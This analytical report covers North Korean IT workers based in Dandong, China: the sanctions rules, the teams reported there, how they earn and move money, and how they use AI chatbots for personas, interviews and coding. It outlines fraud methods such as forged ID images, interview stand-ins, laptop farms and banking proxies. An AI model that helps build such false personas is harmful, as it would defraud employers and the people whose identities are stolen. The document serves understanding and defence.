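# Dandong, China, as a base for North Korean IT workers using AI

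## Who North Korea's IT workers are and how the job fraud works

Dandong is a city in Liaoning province, China, across the Yalu River from Sinuiju, North Korea. Several governments and a Seoul-based news outlet report that teams of North Korean programmers live there, take remote jobs under false names and pass most of their pay to the North Korean state. Part of that money goes to bodies that the UN has sanctioned for their role in nuclear and missile programmes. China hosts more of these programmers than any other country, although a UN Security Council resolution required it to send them home by December 2019. Reports on Dandong itself are few and short, and they are hard to understand without knowing about the wider scheme.

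Most of the public detail on that scheme comes from *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). (DPRK is North Korea's official abbreviation.) MSMT consists of eleven states: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They set it up in October 2024, according to their *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers* (2026), as copied on the sanctions website Mr. Sanctions. The UN's Panel of Experts on North Korea had ended that year, and the eleven states have since asked the Security Council to restore it. MSMT is not a UN body, though journalists sometimes mistake it for one. Greig's *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (2026) credited MSMT's findings to the UN and put IT workers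 in China and about 40 other countries, whereas MSMT lists eight countries, including China.

MSMT draws on information from its member governments, open sources and private firms, including the cryptocurrency tracer Chainalysis, the security company Mandiant and the freelance marketplace Upwork. It says it checked the material against multiple sources and has "high confidence" in it. Outsiders can rarely repeat the check. Most footnotes for the Chinese cases read only "MSMT Participating State information", without naming the state or citing a document. North Korea's government rejects MSMT's work and called it a US-backed "ghost group" in September 2026, according to Hou (2026), *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*.

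### IT workers, hackers and labourers

North Korean state bodies send citizens abroad, or assign them at home, to earn money through software and other computer work. These IT workers usually use false identities. Much of their work is real, but they hide who does it and where the pay goes. One IT worker in Laos, posing as a Ukrainian, wrote software for a European manufacturer for about a year and probably earned more than €200,000. Developers from the same team freelanced for one American software company for eight years.

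North Korea's state hackers have a different job from its IT workers. They break into companies to steal cryptocurrency or secrets. The most capable of them serve in the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the main foreign intelligence agency. The hackers bring in more money than the IT workers, but in large, irregular sums. MSMT estimates that they stole at least $1.19 billion in 2024, and a single theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 brought in $1.4 billion. The US State Department counts more than $2 billion for all of 2025, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

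IT work and hacking overlap. MSMT, relying on a private partner, links IT workers to several thefts in 2024, the largest from a blockchain game called Munchables. That March, a developer on the game's team, probably an IT worker, helped steal about $62.5 million in cryptocurrency. Transfer services capped each transaction at a tiny fraction of that amount, so the thieves could not move most of it, and they gave the money back after cashing out $6,220. MSMT also describes a hacker who ran the computer systems of hundreds of IT workers, and a team of IT workers that had spread malware since at least June 2023 on its leader's orders.

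In *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report*, 38 North, a publication that specialises in North Korea, objects that MSMT treats IT workers as an arm of the hacking programme and so overlooks that IT work is a business with its own finances and organisation. The Munchables case partly supports this objection, since the culprits could write the code for a theft but had little idea how to launder the proceeds. MSMT's cases establish that some IT workers steal, but there are too few cases to show how often a salaried job ends in theft.

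Ordinary labourers are far more numerous than either. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that 35,600 to 101,280 North Koreans work in at least 17 countries, including 20,000 to 70,000 in China. The average labourer in Russia earns about $7,500 a year, and the state takes 80 to 90 percent of labourers' wages. An IT worker is supposed to bring in more than $7,500 a month. Labourers and IT workers can still be housed together, and MSMT reports a Dandong software team in the dormitory of a clothing factory.

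### Delegations, quotas and pay

North Korean IT workers abroad live together in delegations, which are teams posted by a North Korean company or agency under one manager. One delegation in Vientiane, the capital of Laos, had at least eight members and occupied part of an apartment complex. Veterans taught new arrivals programming and English before leaving.

The company that sends a delegation is often a front for a larger body, such as a ministry, a military bureau or an office of the ruling Workers' Party. The parent body spends at least part of the earnings on its own activities, including weapons, domestic construction projects and consumer goods. The delegation's manager is responsible for the team's results and finds the identity documents and payment accounts that its members need. In some delegations, the Ministry of State Security also enforces ideology and tries to prevent defections.

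MSMT says each worker has a monthly quota of at least $10,000, but quotas vary. It also cites a manager in Russia who set individual targets from $3,500 to $100,000. 38 North gives $3,500 to $10,000 as typical monthly earnings, but MSMT gives $3,500 only as that manager's lowest target. Even a whole team can take in well under the highest individual target. Another delegation in Laos took in roughly $40,000 to $100,000 a month in total in 2023 and 2024.

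Workers keep little of this money. According to one MSMT member, a worker owes half of his income to the organisation he belongs to, though the share varies. The government takes at least another 5 to 10 percent, and superiors and partners also expect a share. The worker may keep as little as 5 to 10 percent of the gross, or $500 to $1,000 in a month when he earns $10,000, and some workers have to cover payments out of their own pocket. Even so, a labourer in Russia who keeps a tenth or a fifth of his wages has only $750 to $1,500 for the entire year, which helps explain why people want the IT posting. *Far from home* (Kim and Reddy, 2026), part of a series based on the experiences of former IT workers, describes the job as one of the few careers in which young North Koreans with technical skills can hope to earn money.

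### The three stages of the fraud

Two researchers at South Korea's National Security Research Institute trace the job fraud to about 2017 in *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. The pandemic then made the fraud much easier, because companies grew used to hiring people they never met. MSMT divides the fraud into building a persona, getting hired and receiving the pay.

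A persona is the false or borrowed identity an IT worker uses to apply for and do a job. Some personas mix invented and stolen details and come with forged papers, a made-up career and a photograph, which AI tools can now generate. Others belong to real people who sell or rent out their names or their verified accounts on job sites. The worker hides his location with rerouted internet connections and temporary phone numbers.

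Facilitators are people outside North Korea who supply the workers with identities, accounts, computers or payment channels. Some helpers in Western countries only lend their identity, according to research by the security companies Flare and IBM X-Force, summarised in The Hacker News' *OFAC Sanctions DPRK IT Worker Network* (2026). Recruiters find these helpers mainly on LinkedIn and GitHub, and some do not know what they have joined. Ukraine has a trade in such identities. MSMT suspects that IT workers prefer Ukrainian names because Western employers may want to help people from a country at war.

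Once the worker has a persona, he applies for remote jobs at firms that check backgrounds lightly, bids for projects on freelance platforms, or approaches clients through professional networks and chat groups. He may also supply his own references. Mandiant followed one IT worker who ran at least 12 personas across Europe and the United States and used some of them to vouch for others. The South Korean researchers describe two ways around video interviews. In one, an accomplice appears on camera while the worker claims technical trouble and moves the conversation to telephone or text. In the other, the accomplice sits through the interview while the worker controls the accomplice's computer and does the coding test.

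The employer then sends a laptop to the address in the application, which is in the United States, while the new employee is in China or Laos. The address belongs to a laptop farm, a home or office where a facilitator receives employers' laptops, plugs them in and keeps them running so that IT workers abroad can control them remotely. To the employer, the laptop appears to be on an ordinary American internet connection.

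Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm from her home in Arizona. Between October 2020 and October 2023, she helped IT workers pose as Americans at 309 US companies. The scheme brought in more than $17 million for herself and North Korea. A court photograph in The Record's *Arizona woman sentenced to 8.5 years for running North Korean laptop farm* shows the laptops in her house, with notes marking the company and identity each belonged to. The employers included a major television network, a car maker and an aerospace manufacturer, and the IT workers kept a list of companies they wanted to get into. The public radio station WYSU (2025) reported that they also tried and failed to get jobs at two US government agencies, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

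Chapman pleaded guilty to wire fraud, money laundering and identity theft, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. The judge also ordered her to pay $176,850, the amount she had charged for her help, according to Fortune (2025). That is about one percent of what the scheme earned. The 68 people whose identities the group had stolen received tax bills for wages they never earned, and one could not get unemployment benefits because an IT worker was using that person's Social Security number, according to prosecutors' filings described by Fortune (2025). Facilitators remain central to the business. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged 14 people with helping IT workers get American jobs and seized 187 devices, according to *US announces sweeping crackdown on North Koreans working for American IT firms* (Reddy, 2026).

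The pay still has to reach North Korea. Employers pay into a bank account or an online payment service, and whoever controls it quickly passes the money to seemingly unrelated people in other countries, often China. Many account holders are banking proxies, people who receive an IT worker's pay in their own accounts to hide where it goes. In a Japanese case from 2025, the suspects let an IT worker register on a job site in their names, kept about 10 percent of the pay and sent the rest abroad. IT workers in China often use Chinese citizens as proxies. Western payment companies have closed many accounts, so workers increasingly ask for cryptocurrency or convert their wages into it, and a few have registered American shell companies to collect payments.

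38 North finds MSMT weakest on money laundering, and the criticism is fair. MSMT lists many laundering methods and individual launderers but doesn't explain how they connect. The route the money takes from a proxy's account to a ministry in Pyongyang remains the least clear part of the scheme.

### What the host country must do

UN Security Council Resolution 2375, adopted in 2017 after North Korea's sixth nuclear test, forbids states to give North Koreans work permits unless the Council's sanctions committee approves in advance. Resolution 2397, adopted that December, required every state to send home all North Koreans earning income in its jurisdiction, along with their government minders, by December 2019. It exempted only people who are also citizens of the host state and people who cannot be returned under national or international law. Paying a North Korean IT worker may also break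 domestic law in the United States, Japan, South Korea and other countries, according to IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers*, a joint government warning from July 2026.

Resolution 2397 applies to North Koreans who earn income abroad, so it covers a programmer in Dandong on an American payroll but not one working across the river in Sinuiju. MSMT holds that the work in Sinuiju still breaches other UN sanctions. It reports that North Korea is expanding its capacity to house IT workers in Sinuiju, Pyongyang and Rason because the resolution doesn't cover workers inside the country. These workers can earn about as much as those abroad, but they have worse internet access and depend more on foreign facilitators, which makes their jobs easier to disrupt.

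### How many workers, and how much money

| Estimate | Outside North Korea | Inside North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| One MSMT member, for 2021 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| UN Panel of Experts, 2023 | 3,000 to 10,000 | no figure |
| MSMT, early 2025 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 450 to 1,200 |

According to MSMT, 1,000 to 1,500 of the workers abroad in early 2025 were in China and 150 to 300 were in Russia, with small groups in Laos and several African countries and an unknown number in Cambodia.

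Part of the drop since 2023 may be real. China sent home groups of up to a few hundred North Korean workers throughout 2024, including IT workers, and North Korea withdrew many others during and after the pandemic. But the counts are also hard to compare, because MSMT calls its numbers conservative and the UN panel's upper figure was more than three times its lower one. One MSMT member reports that the number of deployed teams has kept growing. The figure for Russia is probably the most outdated, since North Korea planned to send between 350 and 1,800 IT workers there during 2025.

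MSMT estimates that North Korea's IT workers brought in $350 million to $800 million in 2024, slightly less than the year before. In March 2026 the US Treasury put the 2024 figure at nearly $800 million, near the top of MSMT's range, according to Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers*. The other new figures from 2026 cover all North Korean labour abroad. MSMT puts these earnings at $450 million to $800 million in 2025, and Välisluureamet (2026), Estonia's foreign intelligence service, puts them at nearly half a billion euros.

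MSMT's head count and revenue estimate are hard to reconcile. It estimates that workers abroad average $10,000 a month and those at home about the same. At that rate, its 1,450 to 3,200 workers would gross some $175 million to $385 million a year, which barely reaches the bottom of its revenue range. To reach $800 million, even 3,200 workers would have to average almost $21,000 a month each. So there are more workers than MSMT counted, or they earn more than it estimates, or the revenue includes money other than wages. The UN panel's older head count range would fit the revenue better, though it describes an earlier year. The count of 1,000 to 1,500 workers in China is therefore best read as a minimum.

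## What is known about the teams in Dandong

Dandong could be called a base for IT workers if they live there, if a company or manager runs teams from there, or if someone there handles their money. MSMT's 2025 report is the best source on all three. It describes two companies with teams in Dandong, Korea Mangyongdae Computer Technology Corporation (KMCTC) and Kyonghung Information Technology Exchange Company (Kyonghung IT). It also names a Dandong representative of the 313 General Bureau, a munitions agency with many IT companies under it. Daily NK, a Seoul-based outlet that relies on unnamed contacts, reported a much larger group of arrivals in August 2025.

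| Reported presence | Workers living there | Company or manager there | Money handled there |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMCTC | A delegation of unknown size | An address at a glass factory | Not shown |
| Kyonghung IT | 15 people | Headquarters and director | Not shown |
| 313 General Bureau | None reported | A representative | Cryptocurrency laundering |
| Arrivals of August 2025 | 100 or 150 | Not stated | Not stated |

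### KMCTC

KMCTC belongs to the 607 Management Office of the Ministry of Atomic Energy Industry, which runs the daily operations of North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. The UN Security Council sanctioned the ministry in 2016. MSMT gives two Chinese addresses for the company. One is an apartment in Shenyang, the capital of Liaoning, and the other is a tempered-glass factory in an industrial zone in Tangchi, a township in Dandong's Zhenxing district. MSMT does not say whether the programmers live or work at the factory or only use its address.

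The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions DPRK Bankers and Institutions Involved in Laundering Cybercrime Proceeds*, which announced sanctions on KMCTC, also places its teams in both cities. It does not independently confirm the MSMT report, because it cites that report and uses the same wording, that KMCTC operates delegations "from at least two cities in China, Shenyang and Dandong". The United States is also an MSMT member and may have supplied the information itself. However, MSMT calls KMCTC a Shenyang and Dandong-based company, while Treasury says it is based in North Korea and only sends teams to China.

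An annex to the MSMT report lists 35 jobs held by 13 KMCTC workers. The clients for 32 of them were in the United States, but the workers posed as Americans in only five of the jobs. They posed as Argentines in ten and as Vietnamese in six, and the other personas included Colombians, Mexicans and Serbs. Most of the jobs paid by the hour, and KMCTC had acquired accounts on freelance platforms around the world. So the team seems to have posed mostly as foreign freelancers, who need an American laptop farm less than someone posing as an American employee does.

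KMCTC also looked for customers in China. In October and November 2023, its workers obtained jobs with a regional hospital network there under false pretences. MSMT warns of the risk to the network's medical systems and patient data, but does not report that the workers stole or damaged anything.

The usual quota of at least $10,000 a month is hard to meet at the rates on the job list. The median rate is $35 an hour, or about $6,070 a month at 40 hours a week. A worker on that rate would have to bill 66 hours a week to reach $10,000. Only one job on the list, at $70 an hour, would meet the quota at 40 hours a week.

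A typical worker therefore needs at least two jobs at once. He will often want a separate persona for each, since a client who pays for 40 hours a week may object to him having another full-time job. But one KMCTC worker used a single Argentine persona for three part-time jobs. If the jobs overlapped, he billed 85 hours a week and made about $11,570 a month.

MSMT estimates what the team earned through these jobs. The last column below divides its totals evenly among the 13 workers.

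| Period | KMCTC earnings | Monthly average per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about $1.5 million | $9,600 |
| 2023 | about $1 million | $6,400 |
| First half of 2024 | about $350,000 | $4,500 |

By these figures, the team nearly met its quota in 2022 and earned less than half of it two years later. MSMT does not explain the fall. Payment companies were closing North Korean accounts and China was sending some workers home, and either could have cut the team's income. Investigators may also have traced fewer of the later jobs. The averages are rough because some of the 13 may have joined late or left early.

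If other teams earned as little as KMCTC did, MSMT's worldwide head count and revenue estimate are even harder to reconcile, but one team is too few to establish what the others earned.

MSMT does not divide the workers, jobs or earnings between Dandong and the other city, so anything from a small part to nearly all of the $1.5 million may have come from the glass factory. KMCTC moved the money through Chinese citizens acting as banking proxies, but MSMT does not say where they lived.

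The details are also getting old. MSMT lists passports for 14 people connected with KMCTC, including its president, and seven had expired before the report came out in October 2025. Five of those seven belonged to men born in 1993. These five passports have almost consecutive numbers and the same expiry date, so the men were probably posted to China as a group. They may since have renewed their passports or gone home.

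### Kyonghung IT

The evidence for Kyonghung IT is more specific to Dandong. MSMT places the company's headquarters there and counts 15 people, including a director who finds contracts and manages the developers. They live in the dormitory of a clothing factory in Fengcheng, a smaller inland city that is part of Dandong municipality but separate from the border city itself. The factory employs about 1,200 people, 800 of them North Korean.

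Kyonghung IT's parent is the Kyonghung Trading Bureau, which is affiliated with Office 39, the party office that raises and manages money for North Korea's leadership. MSMT also links the director to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, but does not explain the connection.

The company's main product is gambling websites. Its developers work in teams of four and divide up the software that tracks and settles payments, the user accounts, the web services and the interface. They share code through GitHub. A site typically costs the client $5,000, plus $2,000 to $5,000 a month for maintenance. If all 15 people had a monthly quota of $10,000, they would owe a total of $150,000 a month, equal to the maintenance fees from 30 to 75 sites. MSMT does not give the company's total earnings but says a significant part goes to the parent company every month.

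Kyonghung IT has other sources of income. Its workers have copied account details from clients' databases and sold the personal data, and they have helped criminal organisations push gambling sites up the search results. They also look for ordinary freelance work, usually posing as cheap Chinese developers. To build such a persona, a worker puts his own portrait on a picture of a Chinese identity card found online. He then looks up the card's real owner, for instance on LinkedIn, and copies that person's career and certificates. One developer built a social media site for a company established in Cyprus.

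Building gambling sites for criminal groups is a different business from the remote work that has alarmed American employers. The groups have little reason to check who wrote a site, and the developers don't need to go through a company's hiring process. Kyonghung IT is therefore good evidence that North Korean programmers live and work in the Dandong area, but weaker evidence that people there hold salaried remote jobs at Western firms.

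South Korea's National Intelligence Service had already exposed the company in February 2024. South Korea belongs to MSMT, so MSMT's account is probably based at least partly on the same intelligence. MSMT does not say when it last confirmed that the team was in Fengcheng. Several of the online accounts it lists for the workers are now defunct, and the team may have moved after two rounds of publicity.

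### The 313 General Bureau's representative

The 313 General Bureau answers to the Munitions Industry Department, which oversees North Korea's nuclear programme and plays a key role in its ballistic missile programme. According to MSMT, the bureau has more IT worker companies than any other North Korean body. It has one representative in Dandong and another in Yanji, a city in neighbouring Jilin province. Both representatives have laundered Bitcoin, Bitcoin Cash and the dollar-pegged token Tether and turned them into cash through Chinese accomplices.

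This is the clearest sign that North Koreans handle IT money in Dandong, but MSMT doesn't say who earned the cryptocurrency. The bureau's IT companies are an obvious source, and MSMT describes the two men in its chapter on IT workers. However, it gives no amounts or dates and doesn't mention the Dandong representative managing a team. He could be collecting from programmers in several cities, or cashing out stolen funds.

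In 2017 a Chinese trader laundered stolen bitcoin and paid the proceeds into an account that a North Korean hacker used under another person's name at the Agricultural Bank of China in Dandong. The case shows that money from North Korean cybercrime was already reaching the city then, but it doesn't show that IT workers' pay goes through Dandong.

### The arrivals of August 2025

Daily NK reported in autumn 2025 that North Korea had sent about 100 IT workers to Dandong to set up a new base. The men, in their 20s and 30s, had trained in Pyongyang, waited months for their orders and crossed from Sinuiju in late August. They were to rent apartments and other homes around the city, live together and earn money from apps and websites. Daily NK called it the first relatively large dispatch of IT workers to Dandong since the pandemic.

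If this is right, another 100 people would at least quadruple the known total in Dandong. MSMT names 17 people connected with KMCTC, and even if all of them lived in the city, they and the Kyonghung IT team would come to only 32.

Daily NK's story rests on one unnamed source in China, and its numbers don't fit together. It describes roughly ten groups of 15 workers, or about 150 people. The groups may include managers and minders, more workers may have been due to follow, or the source may have been guessing, but Daily NK doesn't say. It adds that the men will probably also hack and steal cryptocurrency, but it infers this from the pressure on them to earn. The Insider (2025) also carried the story, but it cited Daily NK and so isn't a second source.

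MSMT neither confirms nor contradicts the report. Its 2025 study covers events up to September of that year and includes no such group among its cases in China. However, its head count for China dates from early 2025, before the men reportedly arrived.

Daily NK describes the move as unusual. It says that IT workers normally enter China in groups of about ten and settle in Shenyang or Jilin province. Few have gone to Dandong, because they put security first and the city is closely watched due to its many North Korean trade officials and labourers.

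Both Dandong addresses in the two MSMT cases are factories, and the one in Fengcheng already houses hundreds of North Koreans. Fifteen more would attract less notice there than in a city apartment, and the factory presumably already has arrangements for feeding and supervising them. The hundred young men in Daily NK's account would be far more exposed in rented homes, which makes the account a little surprising unless North Korea expected the local authorities to leave them alone. Daily NK connects the dispatch with warmer relations between North Korea and China, although the men left before Kim Jong Un's visit to Beijing that September.

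### Shenyang's larger role

Shenyang is more likely than Dandong to be the centre of this business in Liaoning. Besides KMCTC's apartment, MSMT locates a delegation there called Shenyang GeumpungRi Network Technology. It belongs to Chinyong, an IT company under North Korea's Ministry of National Defence that also has teams in Russia and Laos. MSMT lists several Chinese bank accounts that the Shenyang team controls.

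A North Korean banker in Shenyang, who represents the UN-sanctioned Tanchon Commercial Bank, also moves money for IT workers. In late 2023 he processed nearly $4 million in payments for North Koreans, including an IT worker from the 313 General Bureau. In January 2025 he helped another IT company, Ryugyong, launder its earnings. He has used cards from at least 15 Chinese banks, including Dandong Rural Commercial Bank, so a Dandong bank's name in payment records is poor evidence that anyone handled the money in Dandong.

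Other teams work elsewhere in the province. North Korean animators, whom MSMT counts as IT workers, have worked for a studio in Dalian and taken on projects for HBO Max, Amazon and Japanese studios without revealing their nationality. Dandong is one of several places in north-eastern China where such teams operate, and MSMT's evidence suggests it is a fairly small one. However, MSMT can only describe the teams its members have uncovered, and the 32 people connected with KMCTC and Kyonghung IT are at most about three percent of its minimum estimate of North Korean IT workers in China.

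### Sinuiju and a Dandong trading firm

MSMT publishes satellite pictures of several buildings in Sinuiju, the North Korean city directly across the river from Dandong, and labels them "likely" IT worker facilities. It does not explain how its members identified them, and says only that IT workers and hackers "may" be in the buildings. Even if the identification is right, these workers are in North Korea, so the pictures are little evidence about teams in Dandong. The workers might use facilitators or bank accounts in Dandong, but MSMT reports no such link. It does report that a Russian company, a Hong Kong internet provider and China Unicom have worked to improve North Korea's internet service, which would make sites like these more useful.

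The American business-intelligence company Strider has named a Dandong trading firm in its research on the Chinese companies behind North Korean IT workers. Strider has not shown that the firm housed, paid or supplied any IT workers. Trade with North Korea is a large part of Dandong's economy, so it is not unusual for a local company to have North Korean business partners.

### Labourers crossing at Dandong

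Far more labourers than programmers travel through the city. MSMT estimated in its 2026 report that 10,000 to 20,000 North Korean workers went home from China between 2023 and 2025, and that about 10,000 new ones arrived between January 2025 and January 2026. MSMT expects the number to grow. The report has a section on deployments through the Dandong customs area, but its section on a newly uncovered IT team concerns Russia.

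Daily NK reported that groups of 40 to 50 workers went to seafood plants in Dandong and nearby Donggang between 10 and 12 October 2025, and that about 200 workers left Sinuiju by bus and crossed the Yalu into Dandong on 12 April 2026. Only the August 2025 group was reported specifically as IT workers. The labour figures make that report somewhat more plausible, because they show that North Korea was again sending people across the border at about the same time, but they can't confirm it. A hundred programmers would be about one percent of the year's arrivals and easy to overlook among the factory workers.

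Traffic at the crossing may well increase. Over the next five years, the city plans to simplify customs procedures for small-scale border trade and make more use of the newly opened New Yalu River Bridge, according to *Dandong outlines plans to boost trade with North Korea* (Hou, 2026). The plan is about trade, but if more people also cross, outsiders will find it harder to tell which of them are programmers.

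## What AI adds to the fraud

North Korean IT workers use AI to create personas, get through applications and interviews, and do the work once hired. Anthropic and OpenAI have published case studies of suspected IT workers using their chatbots, but neither names Dandong, Shenyang or Liaoning in them. AI use by the Dandong teams is therefore an inference from what IT workers do elsewhere. The inference is fairly safe for coding and translation, where AI would help any programmer with foreign clients. It is weaker for interview tools, because the groups that buy gambling sites from Kyonghung IT don't put its developers through a hiring process.

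### What the AI companies found

AI companies can see what people type into their chatbots, and some publish threat-intelligence reports that describe misuse and attribute it to an actor. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025) covers banned ChatGPT accounts whose behaviour matched what Microsoft and Google had linked to a suspected North Korean scheme. A second OpenAI case study with the same title covers more accounts, banned on similar grounds in June. OpenAI could not determine the users' locations or nationalities in either case. It has said only that it banned "dozens" of accounts over such schemes, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has been actively banning users if they’re suspected of malicious activities*.

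Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) attributes its case to North Korea with more confidence. Anthropic found the first accounts through public reporting on IT workers, and later ones through information from private partners. It banned "a large number of accounts" and improved its tools for matching users against known signs of the scheme. It doesn't publish the signs that exposed these accounts, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

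OpenAI has since turned to other subjects. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers scams and influence operations, and its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two propaganda campaigns. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) provides more recent evidence on North Korea. It found in October that North Korean actors were expanding their use of AI, though to varying degrees. The people in the 2025 case studies used much weaker models than those now on sale, so the studies may understate what AI can do for an IT worker today.

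State hackers use AI for different work. OpenAI's *Cyber threat actors* (2025) describes suspected North Korean hackers who researched phishing, malware and cryptocurrency targets. Anthropic stopped members of a campaign called Contagious Interview, in which hackers pose as employers and send software developers coding tests containing hidden malware. Anthropic's automated checks immediately banned two of the four accounts they had opened, and the hackers abandoned the others without making any requests.

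OpenAI reported in October 2025 that the Korean-speaking malware developers in one of these hacking cases were active at hours that fitted the time zones of China and Korea, a rare clue about location. All of China keeps the same official time, so the hours don't distinguish Dandong from any other Chinese city. OpenAI did not itself attribute the accounts to North Korea.

### Making a persona

IT workers use AI to produce photographs for their personas and large numbers of résumés and cover letters, according to the CSIS paper by South Korean researchers. The workers also manipulate social media activity, presumably to make the invented person look real.

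OpenAI saw the method change within months. The users it banned in February 2025 had written personas one at a time, often posing as Americans with made-up careers at prominent companies. By June, suspected operators were trying to automate this work with software that would tailor each résumé to a job advertisement and a persona.

Some users knew very little about the people they claimed to be. Anthropic gives simulated examples of their requests. In one, a user asks which country a name comes from and requests a sample Australian home address and phone number. In another, a user asks for a career summary in simple English without typical AI vocabulary, which suggests that the workers expect employers to look for such wording.

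Amazon security executive CJ Moses explained how AI makes false work histories harder to spot, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives*. Amazon has flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Koreans to get jobs there. The tally roughly doubled in a year, which could reflect more applications or better detection.

AI has also made clumsy machine translation a less reliable warning sign. In a July 2026 alert published by IC3, eleven governments still advise employers to look for it in profiles, but add that language models can now write convincingly in a second language.

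A chatbot can't supply a real person's Social Security number or a verified account on a freelance platform, so IT workers still have to steal or rent these. They also still need facilitators, who use AI too. *How AI services power the DPRK's IT contracting scams* (2025), by the identity-software company Okta, examines the tools facilitators rely on. Because of its findings, Okta changed its own hiring process and added identity checks to its product.

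### Applications and interviews

The Wall Street Journal tracked a small team led by someone codenamed "Eagle Vision" for more than a year and published the results in August 2026. Its reporters used browser histories, emails, calendars and screen recordings leaked from the workers' computers, according to The Yeshiva World's *NORTH KOREA INFILTRATION*. They also traced the team's cryptocurrency to firms that the United States has sanctioned over North Korea's weapons programmes, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Using AI to Answer Interview Questions and Alter Faces*. This makes the link to North Korea firmer than in OpenAI's cases, which rest on behaviour alone. Neither account gives the team's location.

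The workers wrote résumés and cover letters with AI. One asked ChatGPT for answers to software engineering questions just before an interview, and workers also read its answers aloud during interviews. When employers got better at recognising suspicious applicants, some workers began altering their faces on video.

The team applied to more than 1,000 American and British companies in a little over three months. The Asia Business Daily's headline mentions one year, 1,000 applications and 9 offers, but the year was the length of the investigation.

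The success rate was much lower in a second case. The security company Nisos began investigating after a suspected North Korean applied to it for a remote job as an AI architect. It uncovered a cell of 22 people, who used AI to help them in interviews, according to Nisos' *People, Process, Personas*. The table uses TechRadar's detailed figures for the cell, but Nisos puts the number of applications slightly higher, at more than 170,000.

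| | Team tracked by the Journal | Cell tracked by Nisos |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Just over three months | December 2024 to September 2025 |
| Applications | More than 1,000 companies | 166,893 |
| Interviews | Not reported | 21,645 |
| Offers | At least 9 | 76 |
| Applications per offer | About 110 | About 2,200 |

Each member of the Nisos cell sent about 25 applications a day, weekends included, whereas the whole team described by the Journal contacted about 11 companies a day. The two rates are not fully comparable, because a worker may apply to the same company many times, but the Nisos cell clearly relied on volume. The security company Recorded Future found that another group sent as many as 60 applications a day and had at least 22 personas, according to ITPro's *‘The scale of PurpleDelta’s operation is easy to miss’*.

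AI matters most to a team with a low success rate. If a tailored application takes half an hour by hand and two minutes with AI, the Nisos cell would spend about 1,100 hours per offer applying by hand, or more than six months of full-time work, and about 73 hours with AI. The Journal's team would spend only about 55 hours per offer by hand, so it could have found jobs without AI, as IT workers did for years.

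Interviews are harder to speed up. The Nisos cell got roughly one interview for every eight applications, but one offer for every 285 interviews. At half an hour each, 285 interviews take about 140 hours, almost twice as long as the AI-assisted applications needed to get them. Some employers probably held several rounds, so the chance of an offer per employer was better than one in 285. Even so, AI got these workers many more interviews than they could pass.

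The effort can still be worthwhile. An Ohio man told the Journal that he shared a $75,000-a-year job with IT workers and split the salary evenly. A team loses almost nothing when an application is rejected, while employers have to sort through thousands of applications.

IT workers still use human stand-ins as well as altered video. According to IC3's alert, they increasingly use other people to sit interviews and even to meet clients in person. Some teams have their own specialists for this. McKenzie (2026), in *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations*, gained access to a cell's internal chat and followed a new recruit the cell called Jasmine. She was a "caller", chosen for her spoken English to attend interviews and client meetings while others did the technical work. She had no technical skills and had never had an interview, but within days the cell booked her to meet the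 chief executive of a client company.

### Doing the job

Anthropic estimates that about 80 percent of the AI use it saw was consistent with active employment. By type of task, 61 percent of the use was front-end development, which is work on the parts of a website or app that users see. General programming made up 26 percent, interview preparation 10 percent, and work on servers and databases 3 percent.

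Coding therefore accounts for 90 percent of the activity, more than the 80 percent that Anthropic links to employment. Some of the coding may have been for sample projects or hiring tests. The breakdown has no category for writing résumés or messages to colleagues, although Anthropic describes both uses, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

AI may help the workers as much with messages as with code. The security company CrowdStrike, quoted by Tom's Hardware, says they are not fluent in English and probably hold three or four jobs at once. They need AI to keep up with the work and the correspondence. OpenAI also saw suspected IT workers ask for help making company laptops appear to be in the employer's country and keeping them awake remotely.

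If AI halves the time a job takes, a worker can in principle hold twice as many jobs, but he still has to get them. Members of the Nisos cell averaged about 3.5 offers each in ten months, so even if every offer had led to a lasting job, each member would have held only three or four jobs at once on average. For a team like that, AI that writes code faster would add little income unless it also helped them get more offers.

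### Do IT workers depend on AI?

Anthropic claims that the IT workers have a "complete dependency on AI to function in technical roles", though elsewhere it says more cautiously that they "appear unable" to perform basic tasks without it. It argues that North Korea could once send abroad only as many programmers as its elite universities could train, and that AI has removed that limit.

The evidence comes from what people asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In the simulated examples, users ask how to check whether a programming language is installed on their computer, how to use Outlook, and what the code for their own settings page does. One user doesn't understand a colleague's cheerful message about a picnic.

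These questions show gaps in knowledge, but they don't establish that the users would fail without help. Chat records leave out everything a worker did alone, and the most skilled workers may ask the least. Another example is about setting up data-streaming software on a cluster of servers, which many competent developers would also have to look up. Anthropic's statement that IT workers hold jobs at Fortune 500 companies comes from public reporting, and Anthropic doesn't link any beginner's questions to a job that the same person kept.

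Some of the beginners may not have been programmers. A caller like Jasmine would need help with technical questions even if the people writing the code did not. OpenAI likewise distinguished core operators from likely contractors, who used ChatGPT to complete applications. If several people share an account, the skill level of its questions will vary even more.

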